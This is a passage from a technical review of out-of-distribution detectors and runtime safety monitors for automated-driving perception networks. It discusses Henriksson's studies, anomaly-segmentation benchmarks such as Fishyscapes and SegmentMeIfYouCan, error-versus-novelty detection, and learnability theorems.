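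Jens Henriksson of Semcon, a Swedish engineering company, led the longest-running attempt to tie such tests to safety requirements, a series of studies with co-authors from universities, a research institute and Volvo Cars. The series began with thumbnail images unrelated to traffic and ended with full-size street scenes.

### A common framework for testing detectors

Researchers used to test each detector on their own choice of data and metrics, so nobody could compare the results. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed testing every detector with the same seven metrics on the same six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, drawn from four data sources. The easiest pair combines handwritten digits with characters from more than 50 alphabets. The most realistic pairs come from 74 videos of real driving,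 with dry daytime scenes as the familiar images and night or rain scenes as the unfamiliar ones.

Two of the metrics measure coverage, the share of inputs that the detector accepts. One measures it after the detector has rejected enough inputs to restore the network's normal accuracy, and the other after the detector has rejected every unfamiliar input.

The team tried the framework on two detectors. The first was softmax confidence, applied to a network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. Half of the test pictures came from a different collection. The detector's AUROC was 0.857, but at a false alarm rate of 5% it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar pictures. To get back to 91.9% accuracy, it had to reject 77% of all pictures. No threshold could bring the error to zero, because the network misclassified some of the pictures that the detector rated most familiar.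 The results were poor partly because the two collections share some classes, such as animals and vehicles.

The second detector was an autoencoder trained on about 8,000 simulated images of a sunny highway. It perfectly separated sunny highway images from images of the same highway in fog and from images of city streets, with an AUROC of 1 in both cases. But fog alters the whole image, while the shuttle's rain canopy covers only a small part of it. Henriksson and colleagues report no results for the real driving videos.

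Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, also reached perfect separation, but only by averaging errors over ten seconds. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on synthetic street scenes at dawn. Then they added a second output that reconstructs the input image, and measured the reconstruction error at night, in fog, in rain and in other seasons. For single images, the errors at dawn overlapped with those in the other conditions. Averaging over 50 images removed the overlap, but collecting that many takes ten seconds at the dataset's five images per second. The shuttle covers 83 m in that time at 30 km/h. Such a detector could recognise that the weather has left the operational design domain (ODD), but it would be far too slow to help the shuttle avoid a person in the road. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame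 rate to shorten the delay, but it may help little because neighbouring frames are so alike.

### How training changes the detector

A detector that uses the network's own outputs changes whenever the network does. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) saved two image classifiers at every tenth epoch (pass through the training data) and tested two detectors on each saved version. Detection mostly improved with accuracy. For the better classifier, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.824 to 0.875 as improvements in the training method raised accuracy from 89.8% to 94.6%.

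The follow-up, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, covered four networks and three detectors. Besides softmax confidence, these were ODIN, which alters the image slightly and rescales the softmax output to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. The team trained all four networks for 200 epochs on the same ten-class thumbnails and tested them against three sets of 10,000 unfamiliar images. These are the results for the most accurate version of each network:

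| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from another collection | 0.83–0.89 | 46–72% |
| House numbers from street photographs | 0.84–0.97 | 10–67% |
| Random noise, three of the networks | 0.84–1.00 | 1–27% |
| Random noise, the network VGG16 | 0.06–0.33 | 98–100% |

In the last row, the detector had an AUROC of 0.06, which means it rated almost all of the noise as more familiar than real photographs. Earlier versions of VGG16, with accuracies between 85% and 92%, did not have this problem. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which a network keeps adapting to its training images after it has stopped learning anything that carries over to new ones. The other three networks went through the same training without failing this way, so the evidence for a general rule is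 thin. The version that failed was VGG16's most accurate one on ordinary test pictures, so a team that checked only accuracy would have chosen it.

Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10 points out of 100 on the other photographs and 20 on the house numbers. Poor tuning could explain some of this for ODIN and OpenMax, but softmax confidence also varied, and it has nothing to tune. A manufacturer would therefore need to test the detector again after each retraining, even if accuracy barely changed. These networks classify thumbnails, so it is unknown how much the AUROC would vary for a driving network.

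### Pedestrians behind boxes and walls

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) moved the series to road images in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*. They trained a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on KITTI, a public dataset recorded from a car. They then edited the test images so that each pedestrian carried a large box in front of the upper body or walked behind a brick wall that hid the legs. They also removed the colour from some images. They counted a detection as lost if the network no longer found the pedestrian or if its confidence fell by more than 50 percentage points.

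| Test images | Average precision for pedestrians | Mean confidence | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.874 | 0.844 | – |
| Wall hides the legs | 0.817 | 0.810 | 1.0% |
| Box hides the upper body | 0.791 | 0.704 | 8.3% |
| No colour | 0.814 | 0.816 | 14.3% |
| No colour, with box | 0.784 | 0.698 | 26.8% |

The study has no separate OoD detector and uses the network's own confidence as the warning signal. In the row without colour, the network lost one detection in seven, but its mean confidence barely changed, so it gave little warning. This is probably because a pedestrian the network misses entirely adds no confidence value to the mean.

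Henriksson and colleagues trained two more networks, one on the upper halves of pedestrians and one on the lower halves. With the box in place, the lower-body network was more confident than the full-body network in 60% of the test images. To save computation, they suggest running the extra networks only when the main one has low confidence. That would help with a doubtful detection, but a complete miss might never trigger the extra networks. The test included only 314 images with pedestrians, and it used single frames, so it can't show whether the network would have detected the same person a moment later.

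### A 95% requirement on the risk–coverage curve

A segmentation network avoids the problem of missing boxes because it labels every pixel. If it mistakes a person for something else, an out-of-distribution detector can still score that person's pixels. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with the Mahalanobis distance in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They computed the mean and covariance for each of 19 classes, such as road, car and person, from the network's outputs for up to a million training pixels that it had labelled correctly.

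Raising or lowering the threshold $\epsilon$ on this distance traces out a risk–coverage curve, which plots the network's error on the accepted pixels against the share of pixels accepted. If $P(\epsilon)$ are the predictions that remain and $L(\epsilon)$ the matching labels, then

$$\text{error}(\epsilon)=1-\frac{|P(\epsilon)\cap L(\epsilon)|}{|P(\epsilon)\cup L(\epsilon)|},\qquad \text{coverage}(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{accepted pixels}}{\text{all labelled pixels}}$$

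The fraction in the first formula is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 when predictions and labels match exactly. Equation 3.7 in Henriksson's thesis omits the "1 −", so it gives the IoU instead of the error. The equation before it and the label on the plot's axis are correct.

The thesis uses the curve to check two of three sample requirements. The first requires an IoU of 95% for objects within 80 m. The second requires the network to make predictions for at least 50% of samples inside the ODD. The third limits how often the IoU may drop within a second of video, but it could not be tested because the dataset has no labels for consecutive frames.

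For the segmentation network PSPNet, the error is about 0.12 when the detector rejects nothing, so the IoU is 88%. The first requirement is not met, but the second is. Tightening the threshold until the error reaches 0.05 reduces coverage to 0.62, and both requirements are then met. If the first requirement were 98% instead, no threshold would meet it, because the error never falls to 0.02. In that case, Henriksson says the engineers can revise the requirement, train the network further, or narrow the ODD.

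This is the clearest link in the series between a detector's threshold and a requirement. A safety engineer can see which requirements a given network and detector cannot meet, and how much coverage must be given up to meet the others. That loss grows quickly as the permitted error falls. According to the thesis, giving up the first quarter of the coverage halves the error from 0.12 to 0.06, and reducing it from 0.06 to 0.05 takes roughly another 13 percentage points.

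We can roughly estimate how many of the rejected pixels were wrong if we assume that the IoU pools all pixels instead of averaging over classes. Each wrong pixel then counts twice, once as a false prediction of one class and once as a miss of another, so a share $e$ of wrong pixels gives an IoU of $(1-e)/(1+e)$. An IoU of 88% means that about 64 pixels in 1,000 are wrong. The detector rejects 380 of the 1,000 pixels, and about 16 of the remaining 620 are wrong. The rejected pixels therefore include about 48 errors, which means that about seven in eight of them were right.

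The example would have several problems in a safety case. The curve comes from images the network was trained on, taken from Cityscapes, a dataset of German and Swiss street scenes. On the dataset's validation images, PSPNet's error before any rejection is 0.175.

Henriksson and colleagues divided the range of distances in each image into 60 steps and averaged the results for each step over the whole dataset, so a point on the curve stands for a different distance in every image. They chose this method to show the detector at its best and call it infeasible for online use, so a vehicle could not set its threshold this way. With one fixed threshold for all images, the trade-off for reaching a 95% IoU would probably be worse.

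Every pixel also counts the same, whatever it shows. In a Cityscapes image of about two million pixels, a person 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall takes up about 0.2% of the picture, much less than the road or the sky. If the detector rejects all of that person's pixels, the evaluation removes them from both the predictions and the labels, so the person no longer affects the IoU. The system can then meet the requirement for objects within 80 m even though the person is missing from the map that the planner receives.

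The shuttle still needs a way to handle the rejected 38%. If it treated every rejected region as an obstacle, it would hardly move, and if it ignored them, it would drive without knowing what was there. Henriksson and colleagues also write that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. Henriksson notes that the sample requirements are for research purposes only and that each application needs its own.

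### The same detector in other cities

To test the trade-off on images outside the training set, Henriksson and colleagues ran PSPNet and two versions of another segmentation network, DeepLab v3+, on four datasets. All three networks were trained only on Cityscapes. They set two trial requirements, an error of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. The AUROC here measures how well the distance separates misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones.

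| Images | IoU without rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% error | Networks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 85–86% | 0.91–0.92 | 99–100% | 3 of 3 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360, training (Karlsruhe) | 72–76% | 0.73–0.80 | 62–98% | 3 of 3 |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% | 2 of 3 |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% | 0 of 3 |
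| BDD100K (United States) | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% | 0 of 3 |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% | 0 of 3 |

The detector was useful on the Karlsruhe images. On the larger set, it reduced PSPNet's error from about 26% to 15% by rejecting roughly 5% of the pixels. Rejecting so few pixels can reduce the error this much because the reported IoU appears to be an average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as the road.

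On the American and Israeli images, the networks were wrong much more often and the detector was much worse at finding their errors. It had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to bring the error down to 15%. This is the unfavourable case in Popov and Strigini's analysis. An engineer who applied the detection rate from German streets to American ones would have badly overestimated the detector's benefit.

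For some networks and datasets, tightening the threshold even raised the error, because the detector rejected correct pixels before wrong ones. This happened with PSPNet on several datasets. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could add a requirement that the error must never rise as the threshold tightens.

In these tests, a whole dataset counts as out-of-distribution if the network fails on it. This is sensible before release, since a manufacturer who saw these results would keep the shuttle off American streets until the network had been trained on images from there. But the classification depends on whether the network passes, and a network can also fail on images that resemble its training data.

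Henriksson concludes in the thesis that differences between the datasets' labels did the most harm, and that consistent labels matter more than where or how a team gathers its images. The comparison between KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe, and A2D2, recorded in south-east Germany, supports this. Their cameras and streets are fairly similar, but KITTI-360 follows the labelling style of Cityscapes, while A2D2 splits some classes more finely, with separate labels for ordinary road and drivable cobblestones.

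BDD100K fits the explanation less well. Its classes match those of Cityscapes completely, yet the networks did worst on it. Some of its cameras do not point straight ahead, and its streets are on other continents. Because the study changed labels, cameras and places together, its results don't show how much each contributed.

If labelling is the main cause, many of the errors in these tests are not hazards. A network that classifies cobblestones as road gives the planner the right information, even if the label is different. A real hazard can also go uncounted if two labelling firms draw the edge of the pavement in different places and a detector learns to accept both. Engineers have to remove the errors that exist only in the labels before they can count the ones that a detector catches.

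In Henriksson's series of experiments, the detectors worked very well on small pictures, but with realistic road images the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs were closer together. The methods often needed a lot of tuning, which a team would have to repeat for every new version of its network. Henriksson says in the thesis that the experiments are too few for general conclusions and asks manufacturers to run tests on large fleets.

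### Benchmarks for unknown objects

The Henriksson studies mostly treat a whole dataset as unfamiliar. Driving benchmarks for unknown objects are closer to the example of the canopied scooter, because they place one unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street and test whether the detector marks its pixels.

*Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) introduced one of the first tests of out-of-distribution detection on road images. Its Static part consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them, and its Lost & Found part uses real photographs of hazards lying on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and Uhlemeyer, 2021) later added real photographs in two groups, one for larger unknown objects anywhere in the scene and one for small obstacles on the road surface. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out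 that the two tasks differ because an anomaly is missing from the training data, while an obstacle may well be in it.

These benchmarks use two main scores. Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over all detection rates. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels.

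Progress has been fast. On Fishyscapes Static, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 27% and an FPR95 of 12% for a 2018 version of the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 95% and 0.27% for its own method. The AUROC rose only from 0.968 to 0.998, so the problem would have looked nearly solved in 2018 on that metric alone.

*LARAD* (2026) looks for objects that do not fit the layout of the scene and has some of the strongest current scores. The table also includes scores that the paper reports for two rival methods, PixOOD and UNO.

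| Benchmark | Strong recent scores | What the scores leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | AP 97.97%, FPR95 0.04% (*LARAD*) | How often such objects appear on real roads |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | AP 93.55% (PixOOD); FPR95 0.06% (*OoDDINO*) | Whether the detector finds the small objects as well as the large ones |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | AP 96.59% (*LARAD*); FPR95 1.98% (UNO) | Whether the object is in the vehicle's path |
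| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | AP 90.61%, FPR95 0.07% (*LARAD*) | How far away the obstacle is when the detector first flags it |

No method performs best on every dataset. On Lost & Found, LARAD has an AP of only 77.81%, because its reliance on layout makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. On the same photographs, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.01% as the best result in its comparison, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5% on the validation images. Whether a method ranks first therefore depends on which other methods and which images a paper includes, so a manufacturer would have to test the candidates again on its own recordings.

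An FPR95 of 0.06% is a share of pixels, and images in Lost & Found have about two million, so the detector could wrongly flag nearly 1,300 familiar pixels in each frame. If they were scattered, simple filtering would remove them. If they formed a single patch of 36 by 36 pixels, the planner would receive a false object in every frame. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases, but the single patch would cause far more needless stops per hour.

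The 95% figure has the same weakness. If a test set has one unknown object of 100,000 pixels and ten of 400 pixels each, a detector that finds only the large one detects 96% of the unknown pixels but 9% of the unknown objects. The second figure is the one that matters for a vehicle, especially since an object far enough away to brake for is also small in the image.

Newer benchmarks deal with part of this. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) describes OoDIS, which adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Lost & Found so that testers can check whether a detector finds each one. In PANIC, the detector must also separate unknown objects from one another and, in the harder version, sort them into new categories. The Spotting the Unexpected dataset extends the task to 3D.

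SAFe has the best results on OoDIS, PANIC and the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and how it gets them matters for safety. It uses two large pretrained networks to estimate how likely the image features at each location are under the training data. A third network, SAM3, divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each segment. SAM3 then looks for road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and SAFe gives the areas that SAM3 identifies as any of these the lowest score in the image.

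That last step removes many false alarms, such as those from a drawing on the road surface. But if SAM3 classified a grey mattress lying flat in the lane as road, SAFe would erase the warning, even if the features were very unusual. An average over a benchmark could hide that kind of failure, so a safety case would need a separate test for it. To pick out individual objects, Delić and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances precision and detection on validation images, without considering a hazard analysis.

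The 2024 BRAVO challenge, reported in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), combined two scores into one index. One covers the detection of unknown objects, and the other covers accuracy and the reliability of the network's confidence in rain, fog, snow, darkness and lens flare. The winner, built on the pretrained network DINOv2, scored 77.9 out of 100. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown-object pixels, it also wrongly flagged 12.9% of the other pixels. Methods from 2025 and 2026 have achieved far lower rates of such false alarms on other test sets.

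The relationship between the two scores has held up better over time than the ranking. The scores were uncorrelated across all submissions, with a coefficient of −0.05. Another version of the winning team's network was the best of the team's variants at finding unknown objects, with an FPR95 of 4.5%, but the worst of the DINOv2 variants at recognising its own mistakes on known objects. With a threshold that accepted 95% of its correct pixels, it also accepted 64% of its wrong ones, compared with 39% for the winner. If the shuttle's engineers had chosen between the two networks by their scores for unknown objects, they would have picked the one that accepted more errors on known objects.

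## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones the network gets wrong

The uncorrelated scores in the BRAVO challenge fit a more general objection to out-of-distribution (OoD) detection. A network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs finds errors only indirectly. How much this limits the detector's benefit depends on how often the network's errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, and how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors.

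### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Suppose engineers run the shuttle's network on 10,000 test frames and get these invented results:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The network errs three times as often on unfamiliar frames as on familiar ones (10% against 3.3%), so unfamiliarity is a warning sign. A detector that flags all 1,000 unfamiliar frames and nothing else has an AUROC of 1 for novelty, but it catches only 100 of the 400 errors, and 90% of the frames it flags are ones the network got right. If the detector's score is unrelated to errors within the familiar group and within the unfamiliar group, its AUROC for separating wrong outputs from right ones is 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

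In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for detecting inputs the network gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, rather than inputs that are out of distribution. The scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right, $\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. An ideal monitor rejects every input outside that set. Like the detection rate, the scope is specific to one version of the network.

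They also object that nobody can say exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar. One of their networks correctly classifies 93.7% of a set of small photographs. When they brighten the photographs in three steps, accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Whether the mildest step counts as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice, and it affects how useful a detector looks. On equal numbers of original and slightly brightened photographs, a perfect detector, which flags every brightened photograph and no originals, would catch 76% of the network's errors, but 80% of its alarms would be for photographs the network classified correctly. With the strongest brightening, it would catch 91% of the errors, and 38% of its alarms would be unneeded.

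### Monitors tested on traffic signs and small photographs

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Sena Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) uses 79 test sets built from images of German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images belonged to new classes or had noise, severe sensor faults, changed weather or lighting, or adversarial alterations, which are small changes designed to make a network fail.

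They attached three monitors to a small classifier. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input image and flags it if the result differs too much from the original. Outside-the-Box records the range of activations inside the network during training and flags inputs that fall outside it. The third was ODIN, which works on the network's confidence. They scored how well each monitor detected unfamiliar images with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. These are some of the results:

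| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | Everyday objects | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Everyday objects | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | German signs in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs | German signs in heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sena Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one. They then measured the classifier's score on familiar images when a monitor's alarm cancelled its answer. Because the monitors cancelled many correct answers, the score fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 on German signs, and from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64 on everyday objects. The monitors also took up about 96% of the computing time, and ALOOC needed 0.22 seconds per image, too long for a camera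 that delivers ten images a second.

The individual figures should be read with some caution. ALOOC missed 29% of the altered signs in both snow and fog, but its false alarm rate was 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test. The familiar images in both tests came from the same collection, so differences in settings probably explain more of that gap than the weather does. ODIN rejected 99% of the familiar signs in the Belgian test, even though its threshold was supposed to be the lowest confidence it had produced on training images. The experiment shows how badly a monitor can perform with a poorly chosen threshold, which is a realistic danger, but some of these monitors might have performed acceptably with a better one.

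The Belgian test also shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. Many Belgian signs look almost the same as their German counterparts, and a network could read them correctly. The benchmark still counts a failure every time the monitor accepts a Belgian sign, even if the network reads it correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OoD detector so that detector quality would not affect their results. They used CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images as familiar data, and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial images. They ran two networks on each pair, which made 54 tests.

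In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more in the other tests, and many of its alarms there were for images the network had classified correctly.

Even 93% is too high for real roads, because images of new classes make up a far larger share of these test sets than of what a vehicle encounters. A classifier cannot correctly label a class it wasn't trained on, so every image of a new class counts as an error. If half the images show new classes and the network gets 6% of the others wrong, a perfect OoD detector catches 94% of the errors. That share falls to 14% if only one image in 100 shows a new class.

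Out-of-model-scope detection is more closely tied to the hazard than OoD detection is, but it still includes harmless errors. Labelling the canopied scooter as a cyclist, for example, is harmless because the shuttle would brake for either.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 tests, and the ranking depended on what they measured. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of network errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images, so a manufacturer that chose by the OoD results could have passed it over. The team also tried leaving images that the network had misclassified out of that monitor's training, because they are poor examples of safe input. One network had misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. The change raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, at almost the same precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*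 (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also judges monitors by the errors they reject, partly because this avoids having to define what is out-of-distribution.

### Simple confidence against dedicated detectors

The network's own confidence is a strong alternative to out-of-distribution detection for catching errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared softmax confidence with methods that researchers in four fields say can detect failures. The test images included wildlife, tissue samples and house numbers, and the changes ranged from 15 kinds of image corruption to new classes.

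Their main score is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the network's error on accepted images averaged over all thresholds. These are the results for a vision transformer, a large pretrained network, that they trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
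| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from the Tiny ImageNet collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. According to Jaeger and colleagues, dedicated OoD methods did best only when the new classes were very different from the training data. Even then, the Mahalanobis distance did not always do better, as the last row shows. The second row is probably the closest match for the shuttle, since a person under a canopy is an unusual member of a known class. In that row, the error with the Mahalanobis distance was more than twice as high.

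Softmax confidence is the best of these methods, but it may still not be good enough, since it did poorly in Henriksson's early test. The area under the curve also averages over thresholds that no vehicle would use, such as one that rejects 90% of all images.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that a computer with limited numerical precision rounds very high confidences to exactly 1, so it can no longer rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.95 at 64-bit precision, 0.86 at 32-bit and 0.69 at 16-bit. An engineer who lowers the precision to save computing time in the vehicle could make confidence much less useful for detecting errors without changing the network's answers.

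### Tests on object detectors

All these experiments used classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Tests on object detectors are fewer and more recent. An object detector can miss a person entirely, in which case it produces no bounding box to score.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on the object detector YOLOv8 with 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. They called an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it. Their own monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a large network pretrained on general images. Two further encoders convert these features into two lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm when the angle between the lists is too large. The team trained it on images in which YOLOv8 had missed someone and images in which it had not.

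The comparison methods were OoD detectors that check YOLOv8's features against the training data. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image, ViM measures the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in training, and GRAM checks correlations between features. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary photographs, the network found these shares of the people in the images that each monitor accepted:

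| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

Without any monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people in the ordinary photographs. The OoD detectors improved on this by about one percentage point, and the trained error monitor by 20. This is the clearest recent evidence that OoD detectors catch few of the people the network misses in familiar images.

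KGFP's average advantage over the best OoD detector shrinks to only 1.4 points on unfamiliar styles, which include cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. On sketches, it does worse than KNN and ViM. A monitor that has learned from errors on familiar images can also fail on unfamiliar ones.

KGFP learned from labelled examples of misses, while the OoD detectors had only the training images, so some of the difference may come from the labels and not the design. The comparison also used no images from a vehicle's camera. The score leaves out everyone in a rejected image, so a monitor could do better by rejecting crowded scenes, where the network misses the most people. The shuttle would then have to react in those places.

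The mismatch can also make an OoD detector look worse than it is. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses the segmentation network SAM3 to search for objects of the known classes, and marks an object detector's box as unfamiliar if SAM3 finds no matching object there. At the reported setting, the method wrongly marked 5.00% of the familiar objects as unfamiliar, but 4.73 percentage points of that came from mistakes by the object detector, such as a wrong label or a box around nothing. These alarms count as false in an OoD benchmark, although most of them would be useful to a safety engineer. Like any method that scores only boxes, it would not find a pedestrian the object detector missed.

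### When OoD detection can be learned

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but theory limits how far they can go. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call the task learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of classifier as the training set grows.

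Let $\alpha$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation. The error of a classifier $h$ is

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on unfamiliar ones. The algorithm trains on familiar data alone, so it produces the same classifier whatever $\alpha$ is, and the error of that classifier is a straight line in $\alpha$. It can match the best possible error at every $\alpha$ only if the best possible error is also a straight line. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

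$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose the shuttle's camera cannot distinguish a motorcycle under a tarpaulin from a person under a canopy. Suppose also that such covered shapes make up 10% of the familiar inputs and 50% of the unfamiliar ones, and that the detector separates everything else perfectly. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, the detector's error is $0.5\alpha$ if it accepts covered shapes and $0.1(1-\alpha)$ if it rejects them. Accepting them is better only when fewer than one input in six is unfamiliar. The training images contain no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is right.

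Fang and colleagues also prove that the task is not learnable over all combinations in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, if the type of classifier has limited complexity, can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar and could reject any single input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results to the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Both papers also show that the task is learnable under some conditions, for example for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training data.

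*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies more cases in which detection can be learned. It proves that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even with no limit on the classifier's complexity, because any finite set of training samples fits infinitely many combinations of the two. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training sample and reject all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the familiar region. If the size of that region also has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how many samples are enough.

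Under these theorems, a safety case cannot claim that a detector will recognise anything missing from the training data, unless the manufacturer can justify an assumption such as the gap $\tau$. That would be hard for road images, where a canopied scooter can resemble a covered motorcycle. The theorems still allow claims about named groups of unfamiliar inputs, such as fallen cargo or animals, if tests support the detection rate for each group.

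### What features and confidence measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the narrower argument that most detectors don't directly measure whether an input comes from outside the training data. They assume a network trained only to tell known classes apart. In such a network, the Mahalanobis distance responds to unusual features, and softmax confidence responds to uncertainty between known classes.

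In one experiment, a classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then shown dogs. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, almost at chance. The shuttle's network could have the same problem if it learned to separate people from cars and lamp posts without learning what distinguishes a covered person from covered luggage.

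A network can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Photographs that each show objects from several known classes make a network unsure even though they contain nothing new, and confidence separated them from truly unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, methods based on the network's output also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average over 14 models.

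Among the usual remedies Li and colleagues examine, combining features with confidence helps on only some datasets. Training the network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection of most new classes in their tests, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten percentage points. Adding an "anything else" class works when the training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs met later, but they consider such a resemblance unrealistic in autonomous driving because those inputs differ every time. Detection improves slowly as networks get larger, and even the largest network they tested had what they call an irreducible error of more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes.

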